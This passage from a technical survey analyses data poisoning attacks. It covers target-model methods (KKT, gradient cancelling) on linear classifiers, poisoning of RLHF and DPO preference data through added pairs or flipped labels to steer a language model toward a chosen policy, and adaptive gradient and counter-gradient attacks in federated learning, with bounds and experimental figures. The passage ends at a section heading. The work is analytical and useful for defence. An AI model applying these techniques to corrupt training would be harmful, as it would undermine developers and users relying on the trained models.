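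The choice of target mattered as much as the choice of algorithm. Suya and colleagues found targets with lower loss on the clean data by changing the label-flipping recipe so that it updated the model while searching for high-loss points. For the digits, the new target had about the same accuracy as an old one (84.5% versus 83.3%), but its total clean loss was 4,642 rather than 5,428. Getting within a loss-based distance of 0.1 of the target then took 3,206 points instead of 6,762. For a target with about 10% error, the number fell from 5,810 to 2,432.

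Aiming for a well-chosen target model also did more harm than maximising the loss directly. Suya and colleagues let each method add 3,902 points to the 13,007 digits, a share of 23%, and removed the parts of the rival methods designed to evade defences. Their algorithm lowered the support vector machine's accuracy to 84.3%. The best of three direct methods lowered it to 92.9%, and the other two left it near 97%. With a share of 4.8%, the best two methods were much closer, with accuracies of 96.2% and 97.0%.

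### Gradient cancelling

Lu and colleagues return to the first-order condition but do not restrict the agent to two points or to particular losses. Their gradient-cancelling attack minimises

½‖g_P0(θ*) + ε g_P′(θ*)‖²

by adjusting all the agent's points at once. It starts with a random sample of clean points and computes the leftover gradient, the vector inside the bars. It then moves the features of each point slightly in the direction that shortens this vector most, returns any point that has left the permitted region, and repeats. The target stays fixed throughout, so the attack never retrains the model while it searches. In their experiments it changed only the features and left the labels alone.

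This problem is convex when the agent optimizes over distributions, because the average gradient of a mixture is the mixture of the average gradients. It usually stops being convex when the agent moves a fixed number of points, so the search may end at a poor solution. Lu and colleagues also describe a convex version that adds one location at a time, choosing the point whose gradient most opposes the remaining gradient. This resembles the algorithm of Suya and colleagues, but it compares gradients at the target instead of losses and needs no retraining. Lu and colleagues preferred to move the points directly because finding the best new location is often hard in itself, and because the convex version produces a weighted distribution that the agent would still have to turn into a dataset.

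The agent can also use the leftover gradient to judge how well the search went. If the loss is strongly convex, a small leftover gradient guarantees that the trained model will be near the target. Logistic loss without a penalty has no such guarantee, so the agent has to train a model to check how close it gets.

Lu and colleagues tested the attack on a ten-class logistic regression model for MNIST. The clean model's accuracy was 92.35%, and the target's was 70.87 percentage points lower. They compared gradient cancelling with two other attacks, TGDA and gradient matching. TGDA works on the nested problem. Gradient matching has no target model and instead aligns the agent's average gradient with that of a reversed loss that rewards mistakes. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy a new model lost after training on all the data.

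| Added points per clean point (ε) | Controlled share | Gradient cancelling | Gradient matching | TGDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 2.9% | 22.97 | 3.33 | 2.79 |
| 0.1 | 9.1% | 63.83 | 8.14 | 4.01 |
| 1 | 50% | 67.01 | 12.13 | 8.97 |
| 1.15 | 53.5% | 69.66 | not tested | not tested |

The last row shows the threshold that Lu and colleagues use to predict when the attack can reproduce the target, although the minimum they prove for ten classes is lower. At the threshold, the attack caused 98% of the target's accuracy loss, but a 2.9% share was enough to cause about a third of that loss, and a 9.1% share caused 90% of it. Increasing the share from 9.1% to 50% added only about 3 points of damage.

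With the same 2.9% share, gradient cancelling did about eight times as much damage as the earlier TGDA attack. TGDA therefore did less damage because of how it searched for data, not because a 2.9% share could do no more to this model.

On the digits 1 and 7, gradient cancelling did about as well as Suya and colleagues' algorithm, which adds points one at a time. For the logistic regression target with 84.5% accuracy, gradient cancelling lowered accuracy by 12.05 percentage points, compared with 12.00 for the one-at-a-time algorithm and 2.00 for the KKT attack. Lu and colleagues then compared the methods on a much more harmful target, made by corrupting the clean model's parameters directly. With control of 9.1% of the training data, gradient cancelling lowered accuracy by 65.83 points, the one-at-a-time algorithm by 63.51 and the KKT attack by 55.66. So the KKT attack can work on logistic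 regression, and its poor results on Adult may be due as much to the targets used there, or to how the attack was run, as to the method itself.

### What the tests assume

These experiments give the attacker full information, an assumption that Yu calls "not realistic". Some methods depend on it more than others. Gradient cancelling uses the clean data only to compute one vector, while the algorithm of Suya and colleagues needs enough data to retrain the model after every addition. Koh and colleagues found that their attacks stayed strong when the attacker could not see the test set, but that attacker still had the clean training set. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, the attacker knows that the model is a linear classifier but not which loss it minimises, so they could not write down the cancellation equation.

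The agent also has great freedom in what it submits, since Suya and colleagues do not require the added records to be plausible or correctly labelled. Careful optimisation sometimes brought little benefit when the data allowed fewer choices. In Adult, where 53 of the 57 features can only be 0 or 1, Suya and colleagues also tried copying random members of the low-income group and flipping their labels. With as many points as their algorithm needed to bring a support vector machine's accuracy on the group to zero, this method left accuracies of 2.8%, 15.5% and 31.4% on the three groups. For MNIST, Lu and colleagues found that clipping the agent's images to the range of the clean data reduced the accuracy loss from 22.97 points to 11.28 with a 2.9% share. Even with half the training set, the clipped images lowered accuracy by only 28.99 points.

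The models were small and linear, with between 57 and 2,048 features per input, so training a new model thousands of times is practical. Lu and colleagues report that the one-at-a-time algorithm usually takes weeks on neural networks, even though the ones they tried had only a few layers.

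## Target policies in learning from human preferences

Developers of language models often finish training with human comparisons. An annotator reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better one, and the model learns from many such pairs. An agent who supplies some of the pairs or labels controls part of the training set. The target is a policy, π*, which gives a probability for every response to every prompt. Nika and colleagues study how few pairs an agent must add to bring the learned policy within a set distance of π*. They measure this distance by adding up the absolute differences between the two policies' response probabilities for each prompt, then averaging over prompts. The distance is 0 for identical policies and 2 for policies that never give the same response to a prompt.

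### From comparisons to a policy

The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, assumes that each response y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y). An annotator prefers y to y′ with probability

σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

If one response's reward is 1 higher than the other's, the annotator picks it 73% of the time. Adding the same amount to the rewards of all responses to a prompt doesn't change how often the annotator picks each one.

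Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses this model in two stages. The learner first fits a reward function to the comparisons, choosing the one that makes the observed labels most likely. It then looks for a policy that earns a high reward but stays near a reference policy π_ref, usually the model as it was before this stage. It maximises the average reward minus τ times the KL divergence from π_ref, a measure of how much two distributions differ. (Most papers write τ as β.) The best policy has a simple form:

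π(y|x) is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/τ).

Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equal probability and their rewards differ by 1. At τ = 1 the new policy picks the better one 73% of the time, and at τ = 0.1 it does so 99.995% of the time.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which needs no separate reward model. Solving the formula above for the reward gives r = τ log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the learner can write the Bradley–Terry model in terms of the policy and fit the policy directly to the comparisons.

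### Preference learning as logistic regression

Nika and colleagues assume that rewards are linear, r(x, y) = w·φ(x, y), where φ is a fixed feature vector with norm at most 1. In a language model, φ could be the last internal representation of the text, with only a final linear layer trained. For DPO they assume log-linear policies, in which the probability of a response is proportional to exp(θ·ψ(x, y)), where ψ is another fixed feature vector with norm at most 1. The reference policy has the same form with parameters θ_ref.

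Let v be the features of the preferred response minus those of the rejected one. The loss on a pair is then

- log(1 + e^(−w·v)) for RLHF's reward model
- log(1 + e^(−τ(θ − θ_ref)·v)) for DPO.

Both are logistic regression without an intercept. Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, prove the same reduction. They also show why distance between parameters matters here. If a policy picks the response with the highest estimated reward, an error of length d in the reward weights lowers its expected reward by at most 2d.

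Nika and colleagues add a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² to the reward loss and (λ/2)‖θ − θ_ref‖² to the DPO loss. This makes both losses strongly convex, so the earlier results on target models apply. But the penalty is added only once to the total loss, so with N pairs it adds just λ/N to the curvature of the average loss, and its effect shrinks as the dataset grows.

### Teaching a logistic learner from an empty dataset

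If there are no existing pairs, the agent only has to overcome the penalty. Liu and Zhu (2015), in *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners*, had already solved this problem for a teacher who may construct any training item. To teach a logistic learner the exact weights w*, the teacher needs

λ‖w*‖²/0.278 items, rounded up,

and they can all be identical.

The data have to cancel the penalty's gradient at w*, which requires

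λ‖w*‖² = the sum of t/(1 + e^t) over the items,

where t = w*·v is an item's margin. As in the logistic threshold, each item contributes at most 0.278, so fewer items cannot produce a large enough sum. Copies of one item can, if its features point along w*. The teacher sets the margin so that each copy contributes an equal part of the total, and no copy pulls the weights sideways.

Koh and colleagues' theorem on merging points required two distinct points, one for each label. Preference data requires only one, because preferring y′ to y is the same as rejecting y in favour of y′.

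The number of training items the teacher needs depends on the learner. Liu and Zhu show that ridge regression needs only one, since a single extreme label can outweigh any penalty, while a support vector machine needs λ‖w*‖², rounded up. If the teacher only needs to match the decision boundary, not the length of w*, one item is also enough for logistic regression and the support vector machine.

For DPO the relevant length is the distance from the reference policy, ‖θ* − θ_ref‖. With λ = 1 and a distance of 2, the formula gives 4/0.278 = 14.4, so the agent needs 15 copies. Each copy has a margin of 0.97, so the trained model gives its label a probability of 73%. If the agent will accept parameters within 0.5 of the target, it can aim for a distance of 1.5 and needs only 9 copies. Nika and colleagues' own formula rounds up to an even number, giving 16 and 10.

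### Adding pairs to existing data

When n pairs already exist, the agent must also cancel their gradient. The table shows how many added pairs Nika and colleagues proved sufficient when each prompt gets a single response, ignoring rounding and assuming a small tolerance for DPO.

| Learner | Enough with n existing pairs | Enough with none |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF without the KL term | (2n + λ)(q² + q‖w0‖)/0.278 | λq²/0.278 |
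| RLHF with the KL term | (2n‖w*‖ + λ‖w*‖²)/0.278 | λ‖w*‖²/0.278 |
| DPO | (nτ + λ)‖θ0 − θ*‖(3‖θ*‖ + ‖θ_ref‖)/0.278 | λ‖θ* − θ_ref‖²/0.278 |

Without the KL term, the policy picks the response with the highest reward. The agent therefore needs a reward function that gives the target's choices the highest reward by a margin m. The quantity q is m√(SA)/c, where S is the number of prompts, A is the number of responses to each, and c measures how well the features separate the target from policies that differ from it on one prompt. The clean reward weights are w0.

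Any positive margin is enough, so the agent can choose a tiny m, which reduces the bound to a single pair. This matches Liu and Zhu's result for decision boundaries. But as the rewards shrink, the pair needs a longer feature difference. Nika and colleagues' theorem provides this by requiring long sequences of actions, whose features add up. For single responses, their condition holds only if w* has a length of at least 0.64.

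With the KL term, w* is the reward that makes π* the best policy. The term λ‖w*‖² accounts for the penalty, and the other term accounts for the existing pairs, each of which has a gradient of length at most 2 that might oppose the target. For a large dataset, the bound is about 7.2‖w*‖ added pairs per existing pair, so it guarantees success with a minority share only if ‖w*‖ is below 0.14. The number actually needed can be much lower, because the gradients from real comparisons rarely all have maximum length and point in the same direction.

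A second bound for this case shows the role of the reference policy. It has the order of

τ²(K − δ)²/(s²G²) + n/s⁴.

K is the KL divergence of the target from the reference policy, and δ is the permitted divergence from the target. A distant target or a large τ raises the bound, because the agent then needs larger rewards to move the policy. G is the length of the average feature difference between the target and the learned policy, and s measures how much the existing pairs vary in the direction where they vary least.

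This bound becomes very large when s is small, probably more because of the proof than because the task is difficult. Directions in which the existing data hardly vary are usually the easiest to move. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an extreme example for a method that combines several labellers' preferences. One labeller can make the policy almost arbitrarily bad by overstating a preference about a feature that matters to none of the labellers.

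For DPO, the factor nτ + λ limits how fast the existing gradient grows as the parameters move away from the clean model θ0. The rest of the formula grows with the distance from θ0 to the target and with the size of the target's and reference policy's parameters.

Nika and colleagues also prove a lower bound for DPO. For a small tolerance, it is roughly

λ‖θ* − θ_ref‖²/0.278 − n.

This is a condition on the size of the whole dataset, not on the agent's share. The dataset must contain at least λ‖θ* − θ_ref‖²/0.278 pairs, whoever supplied them. With 10,000 existing pairs and λ = 1, the condition requires no added pairs unless the target is more than 53 from the reference policy. A parameter change of that length can shift the log-odds between two responses by as much as 106. Nika and colleagues point out that their bound is vacuous for nearby targets but call the assumption of a distant target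 "not restrictive", which is hard to accept for datasets of this size.

In these results, the bounds that grow with the existing dataset's size, n, give a number of added pairs that is sufficient, and the lower bound on the number needed falls as n grows. The bounds therefore don't support the claim in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) that these results show the agent must add pairs in proportion to the existing dataset. Lu and colleagues' logistic threshold does support that conclusion in many cases. If the existing pairs pull the parameters inward at the target, the total pull grows with n, and each added pair can offset at most a fixed amount, 0.278.

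### Does DPO resist more than RLHF?

Nika and colleagues compare the methods by dividing their lower bound for DPO by their upper bound for RLHF. They conclude that DPO becomes less susceptible relative to RLHF as the target gets farther from the reference policy.

The size of this advantage depends heavily on τ. If the reward model and the policy use the same features, the reward that produces the target is w* = τ(θ* − θ_ref), so a more distant target needs larger reward weights too. With no existing data, the two counts are

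- λτ²‖θ* − θ_ref‖²/0.278 for RLHF
- λ‖θ* − θ_ref‖²/0.278 for DPO.

Apart from rounding, DPO needs 1/τ² times as many pairs as RLHF at every distance. In the example with a distance of 2 and λ = 1, RLHF needs one pair at τ = 0.1 and DPO needs 15. At τ = 1, the two methods need the same number.

The difference arises because RLHF penalises the reward weights, while DPO penalises the policy parameters, which are 1/τ times as large for the same policy. Multiplying DPO's λ by τ² makes both methods learn the same policy from every dataset, provided that RLHF solves its second stage exactly. The theorem therefore does not show an advantage of skipping the reward model, because it uses the same λ for penalties on different scales.

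With existing data, the ratio of the bounds rises with distance but levels off at 1/τ². For 1,000 existing pairs, λ = 1 and τ = 0.1, the ratio exceeds 1 only when the target is at a distance of more than about 203 from the reference policy. Below that distance, the theorem does not establish that DPO needs more added pairs than RLHF. At τ = 1, the ratio never reaches 1.

### Can the agent produce the right pair?

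All these constructions assume that for any vector z, the agent can find two responses whose features differ by z. Nika and colleagues interpret this as taking a given prompt and response and finding a second response at approximately the right place in the embedding space. The agent would have to know the feature map and then find text with the required features, and their proofs do not include a method for doing this.

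The assumption also conflicts with the limit on the features. If every feature vector has a length of at most 1, the feature vectors of two responses can differ by at most 2. The table shows how this limit affects the number of copies that DPO needs when starting from an empty dataset, with λ = 1 and τ = 0.1.

| Distance of target from reference | Copies, any feature difference | Copies, difference at most 2 |
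|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 12 |
| 2 | 15 | 25 |
| 4 | 58 | 65 |
| 8 | 230 | 230 |

The limit matters most for nearby targets, because when the parameter change is small, only a long feature difference produces a useful margin. Even in the capped column, the agent can choose any direction for the difference, which may not be possible with real text.

Existing data can also keep the added pairs from producing w* exactly. For RLHF, Nika and colleagues' theorem uses copies of a pair whose feature difference points along w*. These copies cancel only the part of the existing gradient that lies along w*, so they produce w* exactly if the whole gradient lies along w*, as it does with an empty dataset, but not in general. When the existing gradient pulls w* inward, Lu and colleagues' construction cancels all of it by pointing the feature difference along the gradient itself. This takes the same number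 of copies, but the feature difference may have to be longer.

### Changing labels instead of adding pairs

An annotator usually cannot write the responses. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) consider a malicious annotator who can change only the preference labels, which they call arguably the most realistic case. Yang and colleagues study the same restriction for log-linear DPO.

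Flipping a label adds a fixed vector to the gradient of the loss, whatever the current parameters are. If the model gives the label probability p, the gradient on that pair is −(1 − p)τv before the flip and pτv after it, a difference of τv. The agent has to find a set of available flips whose vectors add up to −g, where g is the total clean gradient at the target.

Since v has length at most 2, Yang and colleagues get a lower bound of ‖g‖/(2τ) flips. For example, if the average gradient over 10,000 pairs has length 0.02 at the target and τ is 0.1, the agent must flip at least 1,000 labels, or 10%. Flipping 1,000 is enough only if 1,000 pairs have feature differences of the maximum length, all pointing in the right direction. If the differences were at right angles to one another, K flips would shift the gradient only √K times as much as one flip.

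Some targets therefore cannot be reached, even by an agent who can flip every label. A dataset of n pairs allows at most 2^n labellings, and deciding whether any of them comes close enough to a target is NP-hard in general. A labelling that narrowly misses the target can still be useful, because the penalised loss is strongly convex.

Yang and colleagues tested this kind of steering on 50 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. They defined a target by flipping seven labels, then had their algorithms look for the flips. Both algorithms found the same seven. The retrained policy was 0.224 from the clean policy, while the distance to the target policy in their experiments was about 0.012. This shows that the search can work when a solution exists. But flipping labels to define the target guaranteed a solution, so the test does not show how often an independently chosen target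 would be reachable.

Kusaka and colleagues make the problem easier by letting the agent set the probability of each label instead of choosing 0 or 1. This roughly matches a setting where many people label the same pair and the agent controls some of them. Finding the smallest change is then a convex problem.

The main result is that an agent can often get the same reward model with fewer label changes, because the labels affect the fit only through a sum of feature differences. Suppose three pairs have the same label and differ on a single feature by 1, 1 and 2. Flipping the third label changes the sum by as much as flipping the first two, so one flip can replace two.

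An attack's total change in label probabilities also has a proven lower bound of ‖c‖²/‖c‖_∞, where c is the part of the vector of label changes that affects the fit and ‖c‖_∞ is the largest entry of c in absolute value. In the example, c is (1/3, 1/3, 2/3) and the bound is exactly 1. Savings tend to be largest when there are far more pairs than features, since many different sets of labels then produce the same sum. The calculation assumes that the features stay fixed and that the learner minimises the expected loss, so the result is only approximate with one label per pair.

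In a larger experiment, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, trained a log-linear policy on 160,000 Stanford comparisons, using 384 features from a fixed text-embedding model. They flipped the 30% of labels whose response pairs differed most in these features, and the policy trained with ordinary DPO then had a KL divergence of 0.155 from the clean policy. For a choice between two responses, that is like the probabilities moving from 50:50 to about 76:24. They describe 30% as a severe stress test, not an estimate of what attackers control in practice. The attack had no target policy, so the experiment measures how far the flips can push the model but not how accurately they can steer it.

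All these guarantees assume a fixed feature map. If training also changes the features, the effect of a flip generally depends on the current parameters. Nika and colleagues leave open whether an agent can reach its target at all in that case.

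## Learners that take gradient steps: adaptive control and its relation to data poisoning

Most of the theory so far assumes that the learner finds the exact minimum of its training loss. Neural networks have losses that are not convex, and training only follows the gradient downhill from a starting point. Hardt and colleagues therefore also study a learner that starts at the clean model θ0 and repeatedly takes the step

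θ_next = θ − η g_P(θ),

where η is the step size and g_P(θ) is the average gradient of the current training data. They also give the agent a new power. It sees the model after every step and can change its data before the next one.

Researchers in machine teaching had already treated training as a control problem. In *An Optimal Control Approach to Sequential Machine Teaching* (2018), the current model is the state of a system and the training data are the control input. The goal is to find the shortest sequence of examples that takes a gradient-descent learner from a starting model to a target. The teacher supplies the whole sequence, whereas Hardt and colleagues' agent supplies only a share α of the data at each step and must counteract the rest.

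### The gradient-control strategy

At the current model θ, the agent looks for data with the average gradient

g_P′(θ) = −((1 − α)/α) g_P0(θ) + ξ(θ − θ*).

The first term cancels the clean gradient, as in the one-shot strategy, but at the current model instead of the target. The second term pulls the model toward θ*, with a strength set by the positive number ξ. In the mixture, the clean gradient disappears and only αξ(θ − θ*) remains. One step of the learner then gives

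θ_next − θ* = (1 − ηαξ)(θ − θ*).

If ξ stays constant, the distance to the target shrinks by the same factor at every step. Hardt and colleagues require ξ to be below 1/(αη), the value at which the model would reach the target in one step. If ξ varies but never falls below c, the distance after T steps is at most (1 − ηαc)^T times the original distance.

The proof does not assume convexity or smoothness. No matter how many local minima the clean loss has, the learner's parameters move as if its loss were the quadratic (αξ/2)‖θ − θ*‖².

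The two-valley clean loss from earlier, ¼(θ² − 1)², has minima at −1 and 1 with a hill between them. In this example, the learner starts at −1, the target is 1, η is 0.1 and the agent controls 5% of the training data. With ξ = 20, the distance to the target falls by 10% per step and drops below 0.02 after 44 steps. With ξ = 2, it falls by 1% per step and takes 459 steps to get that close. The slower approach needs much smaller gradients from the agent's data, at most about 10.5 in size compared with 41.5 for the faster one.

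### The steepest part of the path

An agent that can wait may choose a tiny ξ, so that pulling the model toward the target adds almost nothing to the gradient the chosen data must supply. Most of that gradient is needed to cancel the clean gradient, which in the example reaches 0.385 on the way up the hill. At that point, the chosen data's average gradient must be 19 times as long, or 7.3, with a 5% share, and 99 times as long, or 38, with a 1% share.

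The critical-share formula a/(a + b) applied only at the target for a convex risk minimiser, but for a learner that takes gradient steps it applies at every point the model passes through. The steepest point determines the share needed. If the controlled data can produce an opposing gradient of length at most 1, crossing the hill in small steps requires control of about 28% of the data, even though the clean gradient at the target is zero.

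For this reason, Hardt and colleagues summarise the theorem as saying that a collective can reach any model if the clean gradients are small along some path to it. Their proof covers the straight line from θ0 to θ*, because the strategy moves the model along that line. An agent could go around a steep region by aiming at a series of intermediate targets.

The theorem assumes that suitable data exist at every point on the line but gives no method for finding them. The agent must also know the clean gradient at each model along the way, whereas the one-shot strategy needs it only at the target. Hardt and colleagues' experiments used freelancers' résumés to test whether a collective can plant a signal in a classifier, so they provide no evidence about gradient control.

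### Why changing the data at every step adds power

An agent that submits its data once fixes the loss surface that the learner descends, so that surface must have a minimum at the target and no other minimum on the way. If the agent can change its data during training, it only needs the surface to slope toward the target at the model's current position.

Suppose in the example each of the agent's points has a value z and adds the loss ½(θ − z)². If the agent submits its points once, they must average 1 for the mixture's gradient to be zero at the target. With a 5% share, such points move the learner only from −1 to −0.94, where it gets stuck. The share must exceed 20% for the learner to reach 1. An agent that can change its points at every step can move the learner to 1 with any share, provided the values are unlimited. With a 5% share and ξ = 2, its points never need to average more than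 about 10.

The agent can stop supplying data once the model has passed the top of the hill at 0, because the clean data alone then lead it down to 1, where it stays. With a strongly convex clean loss, the learner would start drifting back to θ0 as soon as the agent withdrew its data.

The agent has this power only if the platform shows it each intermediate model and lets it respond. Hardt and colleagues call this typical of federated learning, in which users keep their data on their own devices and send updates to a shared model on a central server. A firm that collects a dataset and then trains on it privately gives the agent no chance to respond during training.

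### The counter-gradient attack

Farhadkhani and colleagues study a version called personalised federated learning. Each user has a local model θ_n, fitted to their own data, and a penalty λ‖ρ − θ_n‖² ties it to a shared model ρ. The system minimises the sum of all the users' losses and penalties. In each round, the server sends out ρ. Each user then updates their local model and reports the penalty's gradient, 2λ(ρ − θ_n), and the server moves ρ by −η times the sum of these gradients.

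A user who wants the shared model to become θ* can report a false gradient. The difficulty is that the best one depends on what everyone else reports in the same round. The counter-gradient attack uses the previous round as a guide. The user knows how far ρ moved and what they themselves reported, so they can work out the sum of the others' gradients:

ĝ = (ρ_previous − ρ)/η − (own previous report).

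They then report (ρ − θ*)/η − ĝ. If the others' gradients stayed the same, the next shared model would equal θ*. The attack therefore corresponds to gradient control with ξ at its upper limit. It requires only the step size, the last two shared models and the target, and does not need access to other people's data.

In practice the others' gradients change as ρ moves, and the model misses the target by η times that change. In the next example, the others' gradients add up to ρ, so the shared model would stay at 0 without the attack. The target is 1, η is 0.2 and the first estimate is 0.

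| Round | Shared model | Others' gradient | Estimate of it | Attacker's report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | −2 |
| 4 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| 5 | 0.952 | 0.952 | 1.04 | −1.28 |
| 6 | 1.018 | 1.018 | 0.952 | −0.864 |

The shared model settles at 1 and the report at −1, which cancels the others' gradient there.

Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that this always works with the squared penalty if the loss on each data point is convex and smooth, the step size is constant and small enough, and the other users fully refit their local models in every round. If the others' total gradient changes by at most L times the distance ρ moves, a step size of at most 1/(3L) is small enough. Each move is then at most a third of the sum of the previous two, so the moves shrink toward zero. One user is enough, however many others there are,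 because a user can report a gradient of any length under the squared penalty.

Users may care more about their local models than about the shared one, so a variant of the attack steers the average of the other users' local models toward θ*. That average differs from ρ by ĝ/(2λ(N − 1)), where N is the number of users, so the attacker steers ρ toward θ* plus this amount.

### From a gradient to a dataset

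Arbitrary gradients are easy to notice, and users cannot report them at all if the platform collects the data and trains the model itself. A user who invents a dataset, by contrast, can hand over all of it and prove that they did every computation correctly. But they cannot react to what happens during training, so data poisoning might seem weaker than reporting arbitrary gradients.

Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that, in a convex setting, a user can bring the shared model to a target θ* by reporting a convergent sequence of gradients if and only if they can bring it as close to θ* as they like by choosing a dataset. This equivalence holds for a constant step size and several penalties, including the squared penalty.

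The proof turns the gradients into a dataset in two steps. Once the attacker's reports have settled at a limit g∞, the learner behaves as if its loss had a fixed extra term, ρ·g∞. Nothing about the attack depends on time any longer, so a constant local model can replace it. With the squared penalty, a user whose local model is θ_s honestly reports 2λ(θ* − θ_s) when the shared model is at the target. Setting this equal to g∞ gives

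θ_s = θ* − g∞/(2λ).

In the example with λ = ½, g∞ is −1 and θ_s is 2. The attacker thus pretends to prefer a model beyond the target, and the compromise between that model and everyone else's data is the target.

To make the system learn θ_s as their local model, the attacker can then label many ordinary inputs with θ_s. The theorem assumes that, with high probability, a user who supplies enough data labelled by a preferred model will get a local model as close to that model as they like, whatever other users have submitted. Farhadkhani and colleagues call this property local PAC* learning and prove it for linear and logistic regression. A small error in learning θ_s causes only a small error in the shared model.

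The converse is simpler, because someone attacking through gradients could report the same gradients that a user would report while training correctly on an invented dataset.

The local PAC* property depends on how the system weights data. Farhadkhani and colleagues sum the loss over a user's points, so the penalty shifts the local model less when the user has more data. If the system averaged the loss instead, a user with 60,000 points would have no more weight than one with ten, and extra data would not bring the local model closer to θ_s.

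The theorem puts no limit on the size of the dataset, so it establishes which targets are reachable but not how small a share of the data is enough. The mixture formula also does not directly describe this learner, because a user's data affect the shared model only through that user's local model.

### The test on handwritten digits

Farhadkhani and colleagues tried the attack on MNIST with one strategic user and ten honest users, who had 6,000 images each. The target was a model that labels each digit as the next one up. Under the counter-gradient attack, the distance between the shared model and the target went to zero. The conditions were less favourable than those in the theorem, because the other users took only one gradient step per round and the step size decreased over time. A different penalty, which caps the gradient each user can report, blocked the attack.

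They then turned the attack into training data. They constructed images close to the region where θ_s assigns all ten digits equal probability, and labelled them according to θ_s's probabilities. Labels in that region give the most information about where the model's boundaries lie. Random images would also work in theory, but might be needed in much larger numbers. With 2,000 constructed points added to 60,000 honest ones (3.2% of the total), the trained model relabelled the digits as intended.

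For two reasons, this test is weaker evidence than it appears from the number alone. Many of the constructed images had pixel values outside the normal range, so a platform could reject them with a simple check. When the researchers kept the pixels within the range, the attack still worked, but it required significantly more data, and they tried this version against only two honest users. Training also converged slowly, so they started it near the expected minimum. The test therefore supports the claim that the poisoned model minimises the loss, but not the claim that ordinary training would reach that model in a reasonable time.

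They also attacked the last layer of an image network trained on CIFAR-10, with the other layers fixed. They crafted the internal vectors that the last layer receives, not images. They acknowledge that this is not quite data poisoning, because an attacker would still have to find an image that produces each vector.

### A single point for linear regression

In linear regression with the squared penalty, one data point is enough to reach any target exactly. Let g be the sum of the honest users' gradients when the shared model is at θ*. The attacker needs the local model θ_s = θ* + g/(2λ), and the penalty pulls that model back toward θ* with a gradient of g. A point with input g and a label 1 above θ_s's prediction has the gradient −g at θ_s, which holds the local model in place. (The proof by Farhadkhani and colleagues puts the label 1 below the prediction, but then the two gradients add up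 instead of cancelling.)

In the example, g is 1 and θ_s is 2, so the attacker submits the input 1 with the label 3. Minimising the total loss, ½ρ² + ½(ρ − θ_s)² + ½(θ_s − 3)², gives θ_s = 2 and ρ = 1, as intended.

The attack point's input grows in proportion to the number of users, N, and its label in proportion to N², so with many users a basic outlier check could catch it. Farhadkhani and colleagues suggest spreading the attack over a number of points proportional to N², with inputs of ordinary size. Dividing the input and label by N and submitting N² copies leaves the total squared loss unchanged. But N copies of the smaller input are enough if each label is 1 above θ_s's prediction, because each copy then contributes 1/N of the required gradient. If every honest user has 100 points, those N copies make up about 1% of the data. The labels still grow in proportion to N, so they may be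 conspicuous even when the inputs are not.

### Limits that apply to every algorithm

The squared penalty is easy to exploit, but a better algorithm might resist manipulation. Farhadkhani and colleagues use the link between gradients and data to extend to data poisoning two limits on what any algorithm can achieve. Suppose F of N users are dishonest and the honest ones supply as much data as necessary. A robust algorithm should keep the distance between the shared model and the average of the honest users' preferred models to at most C times the largest disagreement between any two honest users, plus an arbitrarily small amount.

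No algorithm can guarantee this for any C if half or more of the users may be dishonest. In the proof, half of the users submit data from a model at −1 and the other half from a model at 1. Either half could be the honest one, and the users within each half agree perfectly. The algorithm would therefore have to return −1 if the first half is honest and 1 if the second half is, even though the data is the same in both cases.

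When the dishonest users are a minority, no algorithm can guarantee a C below F/(N − F). Suppose that 90 of 100 users submit data from a model at 0 and ten from a model at 1. If the ten are dishonest, the honest users all agree on 0, so the algorithm must return 0. But if the ten are honest and ten of the others are dishonest, the honest average is 10/90, or about 0.11, and an answer of 0 is wrong by about 11% of the honest users' disagreement.

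Every dataset in these examples is one that an honest user with some preferred model would supply, so checking for outliers cannot show who is honest. Farhadkhani and colleagues add that discarding a user's data as an outlier may mean rejecting a minority's viewpoint, which they consider unethical where there is no clear right answer, as in content moderation.

The squared penalty lets an attacker choose any model, but the second limit guarantees an attacker much less influence. With one dishonest user in 100, the unavoidable error is about 1% of the disagreement among honest users. If the honest users all agree, the limit is zero.

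### Where the arguments use convexity

The equivalence theorem requires convexity, but gradient control and the proofs of the two limits do not. When the agent replaces a sequence of gradients with a fixed model or dataset, the gradient at the target stays zero, and this guarantees a minimum only if the problem is convex. Strong convexity around the target also ensures that similar datasets produce similar models.

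The hill at θ = 0 in the earlier example shows what can go wrong otherwise. An agent that adapts can bring the learner to the top and hold it there, however small the agent's share of the data, if its points can take unlimited values. As the model settles, the average of these points settles at 0. But if the agent then freezes its data, the slightest disturbance sends the learner off the top unless the agent's points add enough upward curvature to turn the hilltop into a valley. With the loss ½(θ − z)², the agent must control more than half the training set to do that.

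Convexity matters less directly for the counter-gradient attack. It guarantees that each honest user has a single best local model for every shared model and, together with smoothness, that this local model changes gradually as ρ changes. The attacker's estimate from the previous round is useful only if the other users' gradients also change gradually.

Neural networks generally lack the local PAC* property as well, since swapping neurons changes the parameters but not the function. Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, point out that comparisons between gradient attacks and data poisoning on neural networks have often been uneven, because gradient attackers recompute their attack at every step while poisoners usually craft their data once. When both can adapt, the remaining difference is that data can produce only some gradients.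 A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, far fewer than the parameters of a typical deep network, so a single image cannot produce every possible gradient. Bouaziz and colleagues therefore search for images whose gradients are as close as possible to the one the attacker wants, a technique called gradient inversion.

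## Neural networks and language models: what experiments show without convexity

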